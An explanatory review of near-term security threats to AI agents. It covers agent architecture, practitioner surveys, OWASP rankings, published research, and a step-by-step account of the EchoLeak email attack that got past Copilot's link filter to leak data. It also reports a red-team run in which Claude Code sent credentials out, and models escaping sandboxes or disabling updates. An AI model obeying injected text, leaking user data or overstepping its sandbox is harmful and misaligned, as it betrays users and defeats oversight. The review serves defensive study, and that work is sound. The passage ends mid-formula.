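# Near-term security threats to AI agents and models: what practitioners worry about and what the evidence shows

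## What is an AI agent, and where can an attacker get in?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps and can act through tools, such as by reading email, browsing the web, running code or spending money for a user. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent's output can set off an action directly, which is why agents have become a separate subject in computer security. An attacker who manipulates an agent may get the user's files or a payment, rather than just the bad answer a manipulated chatbot would give.

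The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an agent more mechanically, as software that prompts a model, acts on the output, for example by calling a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. The mechanical description is more useful for security because it shows where an attacker can get in. Every turn of the loop gives the model new text, which an attacker could have written.

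An AI agent might be an assistant that summarises its user's inbox, can send mail and remembers her preferences. Email assistants are the usual example in this literature. The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic use this example, as does the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote.

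### The parts of the assistant

An agent is built around a *model*. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the model as a function, y = LM(c), where c is the context it receives and y is the output it produces. The model keeps nothing between calls and has no direct access to the mailbox. Its *weights*, the file of numbers that training produces, contain what it has learned. The company behind the assistant may hold that file on its own servers, rent access to someone else's model, or download weights that a third party has published.

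The *context*, c in that formula, is all the text the model receives at one step. For the inbox assistant, it combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, her saved preferences, the descriptions of the available tools and the emails in one run of text. NIST traces many of these systems' weaknesses to the model getting instructions and data through the same channel.

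The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the context, runs tool calls, enforces permissions and stores whatever must persist between sessions. Usage of this term varies too. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the program that runs it, but that the distinction breaks down in practice because the harness keeps reassembling that material during a run. Anthropic has used "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails a model operates under. But its glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent, uses the broad sense, calling Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

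A *tool* is a function the agent can call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates tools that fetch information, such as searching the inbox, from tools that change something, such as sending a message. In both cases, the model only writes out the tool's name and the values to fill in, such as a recipient and a message body. The harness reads this and either runs the corresponding code or blocks the call.

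*Memory* is what the agent stores and later retrieves. It can be as simple as a text file. According to Anthropic's glossary, the model in Claude Code writes itself notes based on the user's corrections, and the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes' index load at the start of every session.

A *plugin*, in the broad sense, is any third-party addition to an agent: a skill (a file of written instructions for a task), a hook (a command that runs automatically at a fixed point), an extension or a tool server. Many tool servers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation. Suppose the user of the inbox assistant has installed such a server for her calendar.

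### One cycle of work, and who wrote what

On Monday morning the user asks for a summary of the weekend's mail and a reply to anything urgent.

1. The harness builds the context. The developer wrote the system prompt and the user wrote the request. The author of the calendar plugin wrote the description of the calendar tool, which goes in as well. The saved preferences come from earlier sessions, and may rest on something the user typed or on something the model read.
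2. The model outputs a call to the inbox search tool. That output comes out of the weights, so whoever trained them, or altered them afterwards, had a hand in it.
3. The harness runs the search and puts forty messages into the context. Anyone who knows the user's address could have written any of them.
4. The model outputs a summary, and a call to send a reply to one of the messages. By now its output depends on the whole context, strangers' sentences included.
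5. The harness checks the call against the user's permissions and runs the sending tool. The code may come from the developer, a mail provider or the author of a plugin, and all of them rely on software packages that other people maintain.
6. The tool's result goes back into the context: a confirmation, or an error message. Whoever runs the tool wrote it. The model then continues or stops, and may save a new preference on the way out.

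Of all the text and code in this cycle, the user wrote one sentence.

### Four ways in

An outside attacker can target the content an agent reads, the tools and permissions it has, the data it stores, or the components it is built from.

Content is the easiest part for an attacker to reach, because sending an email is enough. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a message from an unknown sender carries hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. An *indirect prompt injection* is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent will read during its task. If the agent then acts for the attacker instead of its user, this is called *agent hijacking*. Kim and colleagues consider this the most constrained position for an attacker, but still a highly realistic one. They add that the planted text can also be false data, such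 as a wrong account number in an invoice that the agent passes on for payment.

Vetting the connection does little against this, because a legitimate mail server still delivers malicious mail. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a similar example from programming, in which a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass malware checks and still load a poisoned project description into the context.

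An agent's tools and permissions determine what an attacker gains by hijacking it, and the tools can also give the attacker a way in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs attribute these actions to the trusted agent. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act for them. The agencies also cite an email assistant with write access to any mailbox as an example of excessive permissions.

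The usual remedy is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. An inbox assistant that can read mail but has no tool for sending it cannot forward anything to a stranger, but it may still leak data. NIST lists an attack in which the model is made to include a web image in its answer, and the request for that image carries private data out.

In *memory poisoning*, an attacker plants something in an agent's stored memory that can affect its behaviour later. Suppose one of the weekend's messages gets the assistant to save a false preference for sending copies of all invoices to a certain address. The user deletes the message on Monday, but on Friday the harness loads the preference again, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found that a gap between planting and activation recurs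 across attacks on agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory during a routine web search and changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

The surveys differ on how much access an attacker needs to poison an agent's memory. Kim and colleagues assign memory poisoning to attackers who already have access to the agent's internals, a level of access they rate as severe but less practical. That seems too reassuring for an inbox assistant, whose memory fills up from what it reads. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injected text can end up in memory and affect later decisions, in which case an attacker only needs to send the assistant one email.

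An agent's components are the weights, the plugins, the software packages and the harness. An attack that reaches its victim through a component the victim chose to install is a *supply-chain attack*. Software has long had this problem, but weights are harder to inspect than code. Someone who trains or alters a model can leave a *backdoor* in it, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted through later fine-tuning or safety training.

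Plugins can also change after the user has approved them. Anthropic's engineers point out that a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, whereas the operator of a remote tool server can change its behaviour at any time. A malicious plugin can cause harm through the code it runs or through the text it returns, because that text goes into the model's context.

So the entry points overlap, and published taxonomies divide them more finely. Kim and colleagues list six attack vectors, and Chu lists seven layers. Truong-Le and colleagues sort 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources into eight classes. Attacks on tools, MCP and actions make up the largest class, while prompt injection and action hijacking appear in the most papers. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study and write up, so they are a poor guide to how often criminals use each method.

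### Harm that needs no way in

An agent can do damage without an attacker. If told to clear out the inbox, the assistant might delete messages that the user needed. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. Anthropic reports real cases among its own models, including escapes from a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) to complete a task. Limits on access help here too, because a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whatever the cause.

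An attacker can also use their own AI to write convincing phishing mail or look for flaws in the user's mail server, even if the user has no agent. The Frontier Model Forum treats this separately from agent security, and Chu leaves human misuse such as automated phishing out of the survey. This is a reasonable way to divide research, since tighter permissions on the inbox assistant would not stop an attack on the server, but the people who defend an organisation's systems have to deal with both.

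### User against developer, stranger against user

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, the user persuades the model to break its developer's rules. In a *prompt injection*, a bad actor makes the system do something other than what the user intended. The owner of the inbox assistant is the attacker if she persuades it to write malware that harms other people, but she is the victim if a stranger's email makes it forward her mail. For agents, the stranger is the main concern because he needs no account on the system and the assistant acts with the owner's permissions.

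Some writers also speak of *direct* prompt injection, where the hostile text arrives as user input and can be hard to tell apart from a genuine user instruction. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic ran an internal *red-teaming* exercise, an authorised attempt to break a system in order to measure and improve it. The researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The model did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the text, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

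### How testers keep score

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. For a rate "at k", an attack is a success if it works at least once in k attempts.

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises against a particular model or defence until it succeeds. A static test instead replays a fixed list of known attacks, which may well be older than the model.

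The choice of attack and the number of attempts can both greatly change the measured success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the center's tests on agents running a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that red-teamers developed against that model reached 81% on tasks held back from development. On a separate set of five malicious tasks, going from one attempt to 25 raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

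Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one for an inbox, because an attacker can easily send a hundred emails. CAISI's 11% and Anthropic's 0.1% come from different test suites with different attacks, so the gap between them doesn't establish a trend. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such comparisons are between results that aren't comparable.

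## What do security practitioners say worries them most?

In several surveys about AI, security staff rank leaks of confidential data as their top concern, often with careless colleagues in mind rather than attackers. Prompt injection ranks low in surveys that offer it as an answer, yet one prominent list of risks compiled by specialists has ranked it first for three editions in a row. Some of this disagreement is about the threats themselves, but much of it depends on who was surveyed and which answers they could choose.

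### Surveys of leaders and staff

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced in collaboration with the consulting firm Accenture, draws on a survey that ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025. The Forum received 873 responses and kept 804 after checking respondents' qualifications. According to CoinGeek's *Cyber fraud most pervasive global threat for CEOs*, the 804 came from 92 countries and included 316 chief information security officers (CISOs), 105 chief executives and 123 other executives.

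The Forum's best-known figure, that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, comes from a question about whether each risk on a list had increased or decreased over the past year. So 87% thought that AI vulnerabilities had increased, and someone who considers them a small but growing problem would have given the same answer.

When asked about generative AI in particular, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading concern and 29% named the growing capabilities of attackers. A year earlier, in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), the figures were 22% and 47%. The Forum calls this a striking reversal. The 18-point fall in concern about attackers' capabilities is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but the makeup of the samples also differed. The earlier survey had only 321 qualified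 respondents, so part of the reversal may reflect a change in who responded rather than a change in opinion.

Darktrace, which sells AI-based threat detection, surveyed more than 1,500 CISOs, IT leaders, administrators and practitioners in 14 countries for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Its headline figure is that 92% are concerned about the use of AI agents across the workforce. Respondents were asked "How concerned are you about the security implications of the following AI technologies", with agents as one of three technologies. For agents, 15% answered "extremely", 30% "very" and 32% "moderately", which adds up to 77%. The total reaches 92% only if it includes the 16% whom Darktrace's chart labels "Not" (presumably short for "not very").

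A fairer summary is that 45% were very or extremely concerned about agents. Respondents were about equally concerned about third-party chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot, at 44%. Darktrace also reports the share in each sector who were "extremely or very concerned" about agents, from 66% in education to 87% in the public sector. These figures seem inconsistent with 45% overall, and probably include people who were "moderately" concerned.

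Darktrace also asked respondents for their top concerns about AI use, with eight options. Exposure of sensitive data led with 61%, followed by violations of data security and privacy (56%) and misuse of AI tools (51%). Risks to the integrity of models, such as poisoning, got 34%, and supply-chain risks in AI components got 23%. "Shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved, came last with 19%. Many respondents seem to have chosen data exposure without choosing shadow AI, which is odd because unapproved tools are an obvious way for sensitive data to leak.

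In autumn 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reported on an O'Reilly survey of 209 professionals. Data leaks through AI tools worried 49% of them, and prompt injection worried 11%. Their top worry about agents was excessive permissions. The sample is small, but the 38-point gap is far outside the margin of error. O'Reilly is a technical publisher that sells books and training rather than security software, so its survey is a useful check on surveys by security vendors.

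*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals that Zeltser and Sounil Yu launched in July. Respondents worried most about the data an AI system handles while it runs and the identities agents use to log in to other systems. They also had the fewest dedicated controls for these two areas. They most often protected AI with general-purpose security tools they already owned, and least often with products made specifically for AI security.

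### Who chose the answers?

Attackers who use AI rank much higher when the survey's sponsor includes them as an option. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026) summarises a Bitdefender survey of over 1,200 professionals in six countries. The top AI-driven threat was malware that uses AI to rewrite itself (55.9%), followed by leaks of sensitive data into public language models (53.5%) and AI techniques for evading endpoint detection, the software that watches laptops and servers for intrusions (52.5%). Bitdefender sells endpoint protection, and two of the top three answers describe threats to that kind of product, though this doesn't mean the respondents' worry is insincere.

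From May to July 2026, the accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. According to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026), half of the security and technology executives ranked attacks on AI systems among their top five preparedness gaps, more than for any other threat. Because the question was about preparedness, some executives may have chosen threats they consider unlikely.

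PwC also asked leaders about AI-enabled attacks, and more than half put each of these in their top five:

- botnets that AI directs at scale
- adversarial attacks, which subtly alter what an AI system sees so that it answers wrongly
- data poisoning, which slips misleading records into the data a model learns from

Darktrace's respondents ranked poisoning and adversarial attacks, taken together, sixth out of eight. The two results are compatible because PwC asked about attacks, whereas Darktrace's list also included accidents and compliance failures, which took the top places.

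Survey answers also vary with the respondent's role. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Bromiley (2026) asked senior leaders and practitioners some identically worded questions. Half of the leaders said that their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the practitioners. The leaders' top concerns were whether vendors' AI works and how vendors treat data (42% each), while the practitioners' top concern was the transparency of AI decisions (40%). The results of a survey that combines both groups, as Darktrace's does, therefore depend on the proportion of each.

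### How many say it has already happened to them?

Many of these surveys also ask about incidents, and the answers range from 15% to 93%.

The lowest figure comes from the *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) by Lakera, which sells protection for AI applications. The highest comes from *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), published in October, for which the IT services company Cognizant polled 201 senior security leaders at US organisations. A briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for agents, also gives a high figure. More than 40 security executives contributed to the briefing, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*.

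| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Security incident involving generative AI, past year | 15% |
| Darktrace | Prompt injection attack | 32% |
| SC Media, on Bitdefender | AI-driven social engineering attack | 59% |
| Darktrace | Deepfake used for social engineering or to trick a biometric check | nearly 62% |
| Bromiley | AI-enabled attack, past year | 78% (45% confirmed, 33% suspected) |
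| Help Net Security, on AIUC-1 | Risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access | 80% |
| Cognizant | AI-related security incident, past 24 months | 83% |
| Cognizant | Prompt injection | 93% |

Timing and sample explain some of this spread, but differing definitions probably explain more. Lakera's figure covers any incident with generative AI, yet it is less than half of Darktrace's figure for prompt injection alone. Cognizant's numbers are hard to reconcile, since 93% had experienced prompt injection but only 83% had had any AI-related security incident in two years. Either many leaders counted failed attempts as prompt injection, or the two percentages refer to different groups.

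Cognizant's poll measures how common incidents are but not the losses they cause, so it doesn't establish its main conclusion that security leaders are worrying about the wrong threats. Only 38% named prompt injection as a top concern, although 93% had experienced it. For context poisoning, in which false or hostile material gets into what a model reads, the figures were 26% and 92%. But a leader who had seen a hundred harmless injection attempts and one costly phishing attack would have good reason to worry more about phishing.

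Victims usually can't tell whether attackers used AI, which is another weakness of reports that they did. In the SANS survey, 33% of organisations suspected AI use but had not confirmed it. Darktrace treats email length as a clue, and reports that 33% of the malicious emails it observed in 2025 had more than 1,000 characters, "indicating probable LLM usage". This is weak evidence, because people wrote long phishing emails before language models existed.

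Reported incident rates also rise with the ability to notice incidents. At organisations where a CISO leads security, 93% reported an incident to Cognizant, against 83% overall. Cognizant plausibly attributes this to better detection, but differences in detection would also undermine comparisons between any two organisations in its sample. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that nobody has yet done a large long-term study comparing incident rates under specific technical controls with those under broader governance rules.

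### Two lists by specialists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes top-ten lists of software risks that developers use to set priorities. In December 2025 it released one for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the ten entries:

1. Agent goal hijack: hidden instructions turn the agent to the attacker's purpose.
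2. Tool misuse: the agent does damage with a legitimate tool.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: someone has poisoned a component that the agent loads.
5. Unexpected code execution: ordinary text leads the agent to run hostile code.
6. Memory and context poisoning: planted material changes behaviour long after the first interaction.
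7. Insecure inter-agent communication: forged messages misdirect groups of agents.
8. Cascading failures: one false signal spreads through automated systems and grows on the way.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
10. Rogue agents: the agent conceals things or pursues aims of its own.

Sotiropoulos and his co-authors led the work, with hundreds of contributors and a review board that included experts from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle. The leaders present the list as a response to incidents. Their announcement names a case for six of the ten entries, but none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or trust exploitation. The numbering is best read as expert judgement, because they don't describe a vote or a count of incidents behind it.

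OWASP has a separate list for applications built on language models. It covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that can call tools, keep memory and set off further events. Earlier editions relied on a vote among hundreds of practitioners. In the latest edition, published on 4 August 2026, the vote counted for 75% and incident data for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to process them. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

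SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the resulting order. Prompt injection is first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving an AI system too much power to act on its own), supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The lower half consists of runaway consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical indexes that applications use to look up documents, and improper handling of the model's output.

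The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on two entries. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. It placed seventh in the final list, two places higher than in the previous edition. Prompt injection won the vote but would have missed the top ten based on the incident record alone, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

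OWASP's project leads attribute the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work so hard against them that few successful attacks reach the databases. Invicti, which sells application security testing, goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. That may be right, but the incident data can't confirm it. The count would also be low if criminals rarely tried injection or if victims failed to notice it. Vulnerability databases also mainly record flaws in particular products, so they may not include a company whose assistant followed instructions in a hostile email. Telling whether the attacks are rare or just unrecorded requires evidence from real systems.

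Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has firmer support because both the vote and the incidents supported the higher ranking. In O'Reilly's separate survey, respondents also named excessive permissions as their top worry about agents. Disclosure of sensitive information, in second place, is also supported by both the vote and the incidents, and it matches the worry about data leaks in the general surveys.

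The rankings differ most clearly on supply-chain risk. It came seventh of eight concerns in Darktrace's survey, chosen by 23% of respondents, but fourth on both OWASP lists. The people who contribute to OWASP's lists build and test AI applications and choose the packages, models and plugins that go into them. Many of Darktrace's respondents buy finished products and may never see those parts. Darktrace also offered "software vulnerabilities in AI tools" as a separate answer, which 49% chose, and a flaw in a third-party plugin could fall under either heading. The 23% is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small, and OWASP's ranking is based on expert opinion and a modest amount of incident data.

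OWASP has commercial ties too. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors for the project in September, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, another security company. Michael Bargury, who sat on the agentic list's review board, co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Because competing companies take part, no single one can easily steer the ranking towards its own product, but all of them gain if customers worry more about AI.

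### A different set of experts

From 11 to 13 March 2026, thirty experts from universities, industry and government met in Valencia to discuss the future risks of agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as horizon scanning, a structured way to think ahead about a fast-changing technology. They worked in three fixed groups. On the first day they imagined uses of agents and what could go wrong, on the second they discussed what makes those problems hard to solve, and on the third they proposed research and policy. Each person wrote down ideas alone before the group sorted them into clusters.

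Four themes emerged: who is responsible when an agent causes harm, what users can meaningfully consent to, whose interests an agent serves, and how to recover when it fails. Prompt injection appears as one of several ways to influence an agent, alongside the default settings or contracts that advertisers and platform operators use to shape its behaviour.

The examples don't require an attacker. If an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant and the booking falls through, the agent moves on to a second restaurant, but the first still has the address. An assistant that schedules pet-care deliveries could reveal when the home is empty, although nobody would class its data as sensitive. The experts also saw a conflict between accountability and privacy. For example, investigators need detailed logs to find out why a medical agent made a mistake, but those logs may contain intimate information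 about patients.

Jenkins and colleagues set out to examine agents through "user-focused security and privacy", and the facilitators specialized in human-computer interaction, security and privacy, so the workshop's emphasis was likely to differ from OWASP's. The workshop produced no ranking or vote, so its results don't show whether accountability is a bigger problem than hijacking. But it adds risks that surveys of corporate security staff easily miss, because those harmed are often customers or bystanders.

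### Which of these threats have researchers tested?

Experiments, unlike polls, can show that an attack works and under what conditions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and sorted the threats in them into 32 families. It then closely examined 22 studies that had carried out an attack on an agent and released code, prompts, data or test scripts.

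For each threat, the table shows how concerned practitioners are and how many of these 22 studies list it among the threats they demonstrated. A study that lists several threats counts in several rows.

| Threat | Concern among practitioners | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11% in O'Reilly's survey (Markovic); first on OWASP's language-model list | 8 |
| Malicious tools and tool servers | Supply chain 23% (Darktrace); fourth on both OWASP lists | 4 |
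| Memory poisoning | Context poisoning 26% (Cognizant); sixth on OWASP's agentic list | 3 |
| Backdoors trained into an agent's model | Model integrity 34% (Darktrace); poisoning fifth on OWASP's language-model list | 2 |
| Privilege escalation | Excessive permissions top agent worry (Markovic); third on OWASP's agentic list | 1 |
| Deceiving the person who approves actions | Ninth on OWASP's agentic list | 0 |
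| Agents that overstep without an attacker | Tenth on OWASP's agentic list | 0 |

Prompt injection has been tested in by far the most experiments, including a public red-teaming exercise that collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. For malicious tools, the MCPTox benchmark has 1,348 test cases based on 45 live MCP servers. There is much less research on what happens after installation, such as a hostile update to a plugin that was harmless when the user chose it. Baek and colleagues also found little on compromises that persist across sessions. Of the 22 studies, 16 tested only single agents, so at most six could have covered the forged messages and cascading failures in OWASP's seventh and eighth entries.

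The low counts are partly a result of the selection rules. Baek and colleagues left out work on backdoors and poisoned training data unless it involved something specific to agents, so there are more than two studies of tampered models. They also required an attack, which excluded studies of agents that misbehave on their own. Privilege escalation is a special case, since many injection experiments do damage only because the agent has permissions to abuse. They stress that their findings describe the selected studies and don't establish gaps in the whole field.

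Studies use "attack success" for quite different outcomes, so the number of experiments also doesn't show how much anyone knows about real damage. In one study the model writes a forbidden sentence, in another it picks a malicious tool, and in a third it changes data in an outside system. Baek and colleagues propose reporting separately whether an attack changes the model's response, changes the agent's plan or action, or causes a verified change in the world. Only the last is close to what a security team means by an incident.

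Defences have been studied less than attacks, with seven of the 22 studies including experiments on them. These experiments omit human approval, even though many organisations depend on it. Fewer than a quarter of the leaders in PwC's survey would let agents contain and fix cyberattacks without a person's approval. Baek and colleagues write that approval can fail when people trust the machine too readily, tire of constant requests, or lack the context to judge them. They leave open how often each of these happens with deployed agents.

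## How does text that an agent reads take control of it?

An agent's model receives the user's request and outside data, such as a stranger's email, in the same context. It has no fixed rule for where one ends and the other begins, so it has to infer this from the text, and anyone who writes part of the text can influence the inference.

### How a model tells who is speaking

The harness labels each piece of text with a *role*, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give the roles different authority. A model is meant to follow instructions in user text but to treat tool text, which includes every web page and email the agent fetches, only as information.

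Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models track these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then put the tool label on messages that real users had written to chatbots. In four open models, the probe still put the average probability that these messages were user text at 76–88%, so the way the text sounded had outweighed its label.

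This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the words around it, for example by stating that the user had written it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the model registered the command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it did so most strongly. This is a correlation, but another of their experiments gives better evidence that the confusion causes attacks to succeed. Hostile text in the style of a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but 10% of the time when they rewrote it to remove the style and keep the argument. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles better.

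### Why the cure for database injection doesn't carry over

CAISI points out that agent hijacking is the latest form of an old security problem. The best-known earlier form is *SQL injection*, which can happen when a website inserts a visitor's search term directly into a database command written in the language SQL. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the search term early, and the database runs the rest of what they typed as a command.

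Programmers can prevent this completely with a *parameterised query*. The program gives the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats anything in the slot as data, even if it looks like a command.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps commands and data separate in a database. It was written by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and published by the NCSC in December 2025. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden sentence asking for approval, both requests feed into the same prediction. Marking the CV as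 data can lower the odds that the hidden sentence works, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore it.

In an NCSC post, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

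Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from classic systems security in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Engineers usually build a guarantee on a component that behaves the same way every time, such as a processor feature that blocks the execution of anything stored in memory marked as data. But a model that blocks forbidden actions 99% of the time fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for those failures.

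Developers can't simply ban agents from following outside instructions, because agents need some of them to do their work. An agent learns to use a tool from documentation that someone else wrote. If a user asks for a summary of a bug report that depends on a second report, a good agent may decide to read both. Whether such a change of plan is welcome depends on who prompted it and how far it departs from the task, but agents can't reliably tell who wrote the text they read.

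This argument means that no one can rule out attacks at the level of the model, not that attacks usually succeed. OpenAI has conceded much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the company calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" but is optimistic that finding attacks early and responding fast will reduce the risk. The ordinary software around the model can still enforce exact rules, as the next case illustrates.

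### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding the relevant results to the model's context. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak this material. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack as a case study. It worked as follows:

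1. The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment or malware. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mention AI. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets it through.
2. The email waits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a work question. To match as many questions as possible, it poses as a guide to several topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeats the instructions under each.
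3. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal documents, and all of it enters the same context. The instructions ask for the most sensitive information there, to be placed inside a web address.
4. Copilot's answer includes an image with that address. Microsoft's filter removes outside links and images written in the usual notation, but it misses an alternative notation for the same thing.
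5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A security policy allows images only from approved sites, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetches other addresses on request. The service contacts the attacker's server, and the secret arrives as part of the requested address.

The researchers' first version used a link, which the employee would have had to click. They replaced it with an image, which browsers load automatically, but the security policy blocked it. Routing the image request through Microsoft's SharePoint service got around the policy but required the employee to accept an invitation. Using the Teams service instead removed that requirement, so the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

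Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and there is no evidence that criminals used it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, though that wording could mislead.

Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, described EchoLeak as an extended version of a leak already found in a dozen products. Such leaks need what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Only the exposure to hostile text involves the model's inability to separate instructions from data. The last three steps of EchoLeak also depended on retrieval that mixed outsiders' mail with internal files, an incomplete link filter and an overly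 broad list of approved sites. Microsoft could change all of these without solving prompt injection.

### Agent data injection: false facts instead of orders

The EchoLeak email contained instructions, but an attacker can also succeed with false data alone, such as a wrong account number in an invoice. The agent then follows exactly the steps its user intended, as *SPA* (2026) points out, but pays the attacker.

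*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 6 July 2026) describes a more deceptive version. Some of what an agent reads comes from strangers, such as the body of an email. Other parts come from software that the agent has reason to trust, such as the sender's address, the number that identifies a button on a web page, or the record of which tools have already run. In *agent data injection*, an attacker writes text in the part that comes from strangers, and the model mistakes it for data from the trusted software.

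Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection in a formula. In simplified notation, I stands for the instructions, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, which always starts out in U:

- Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
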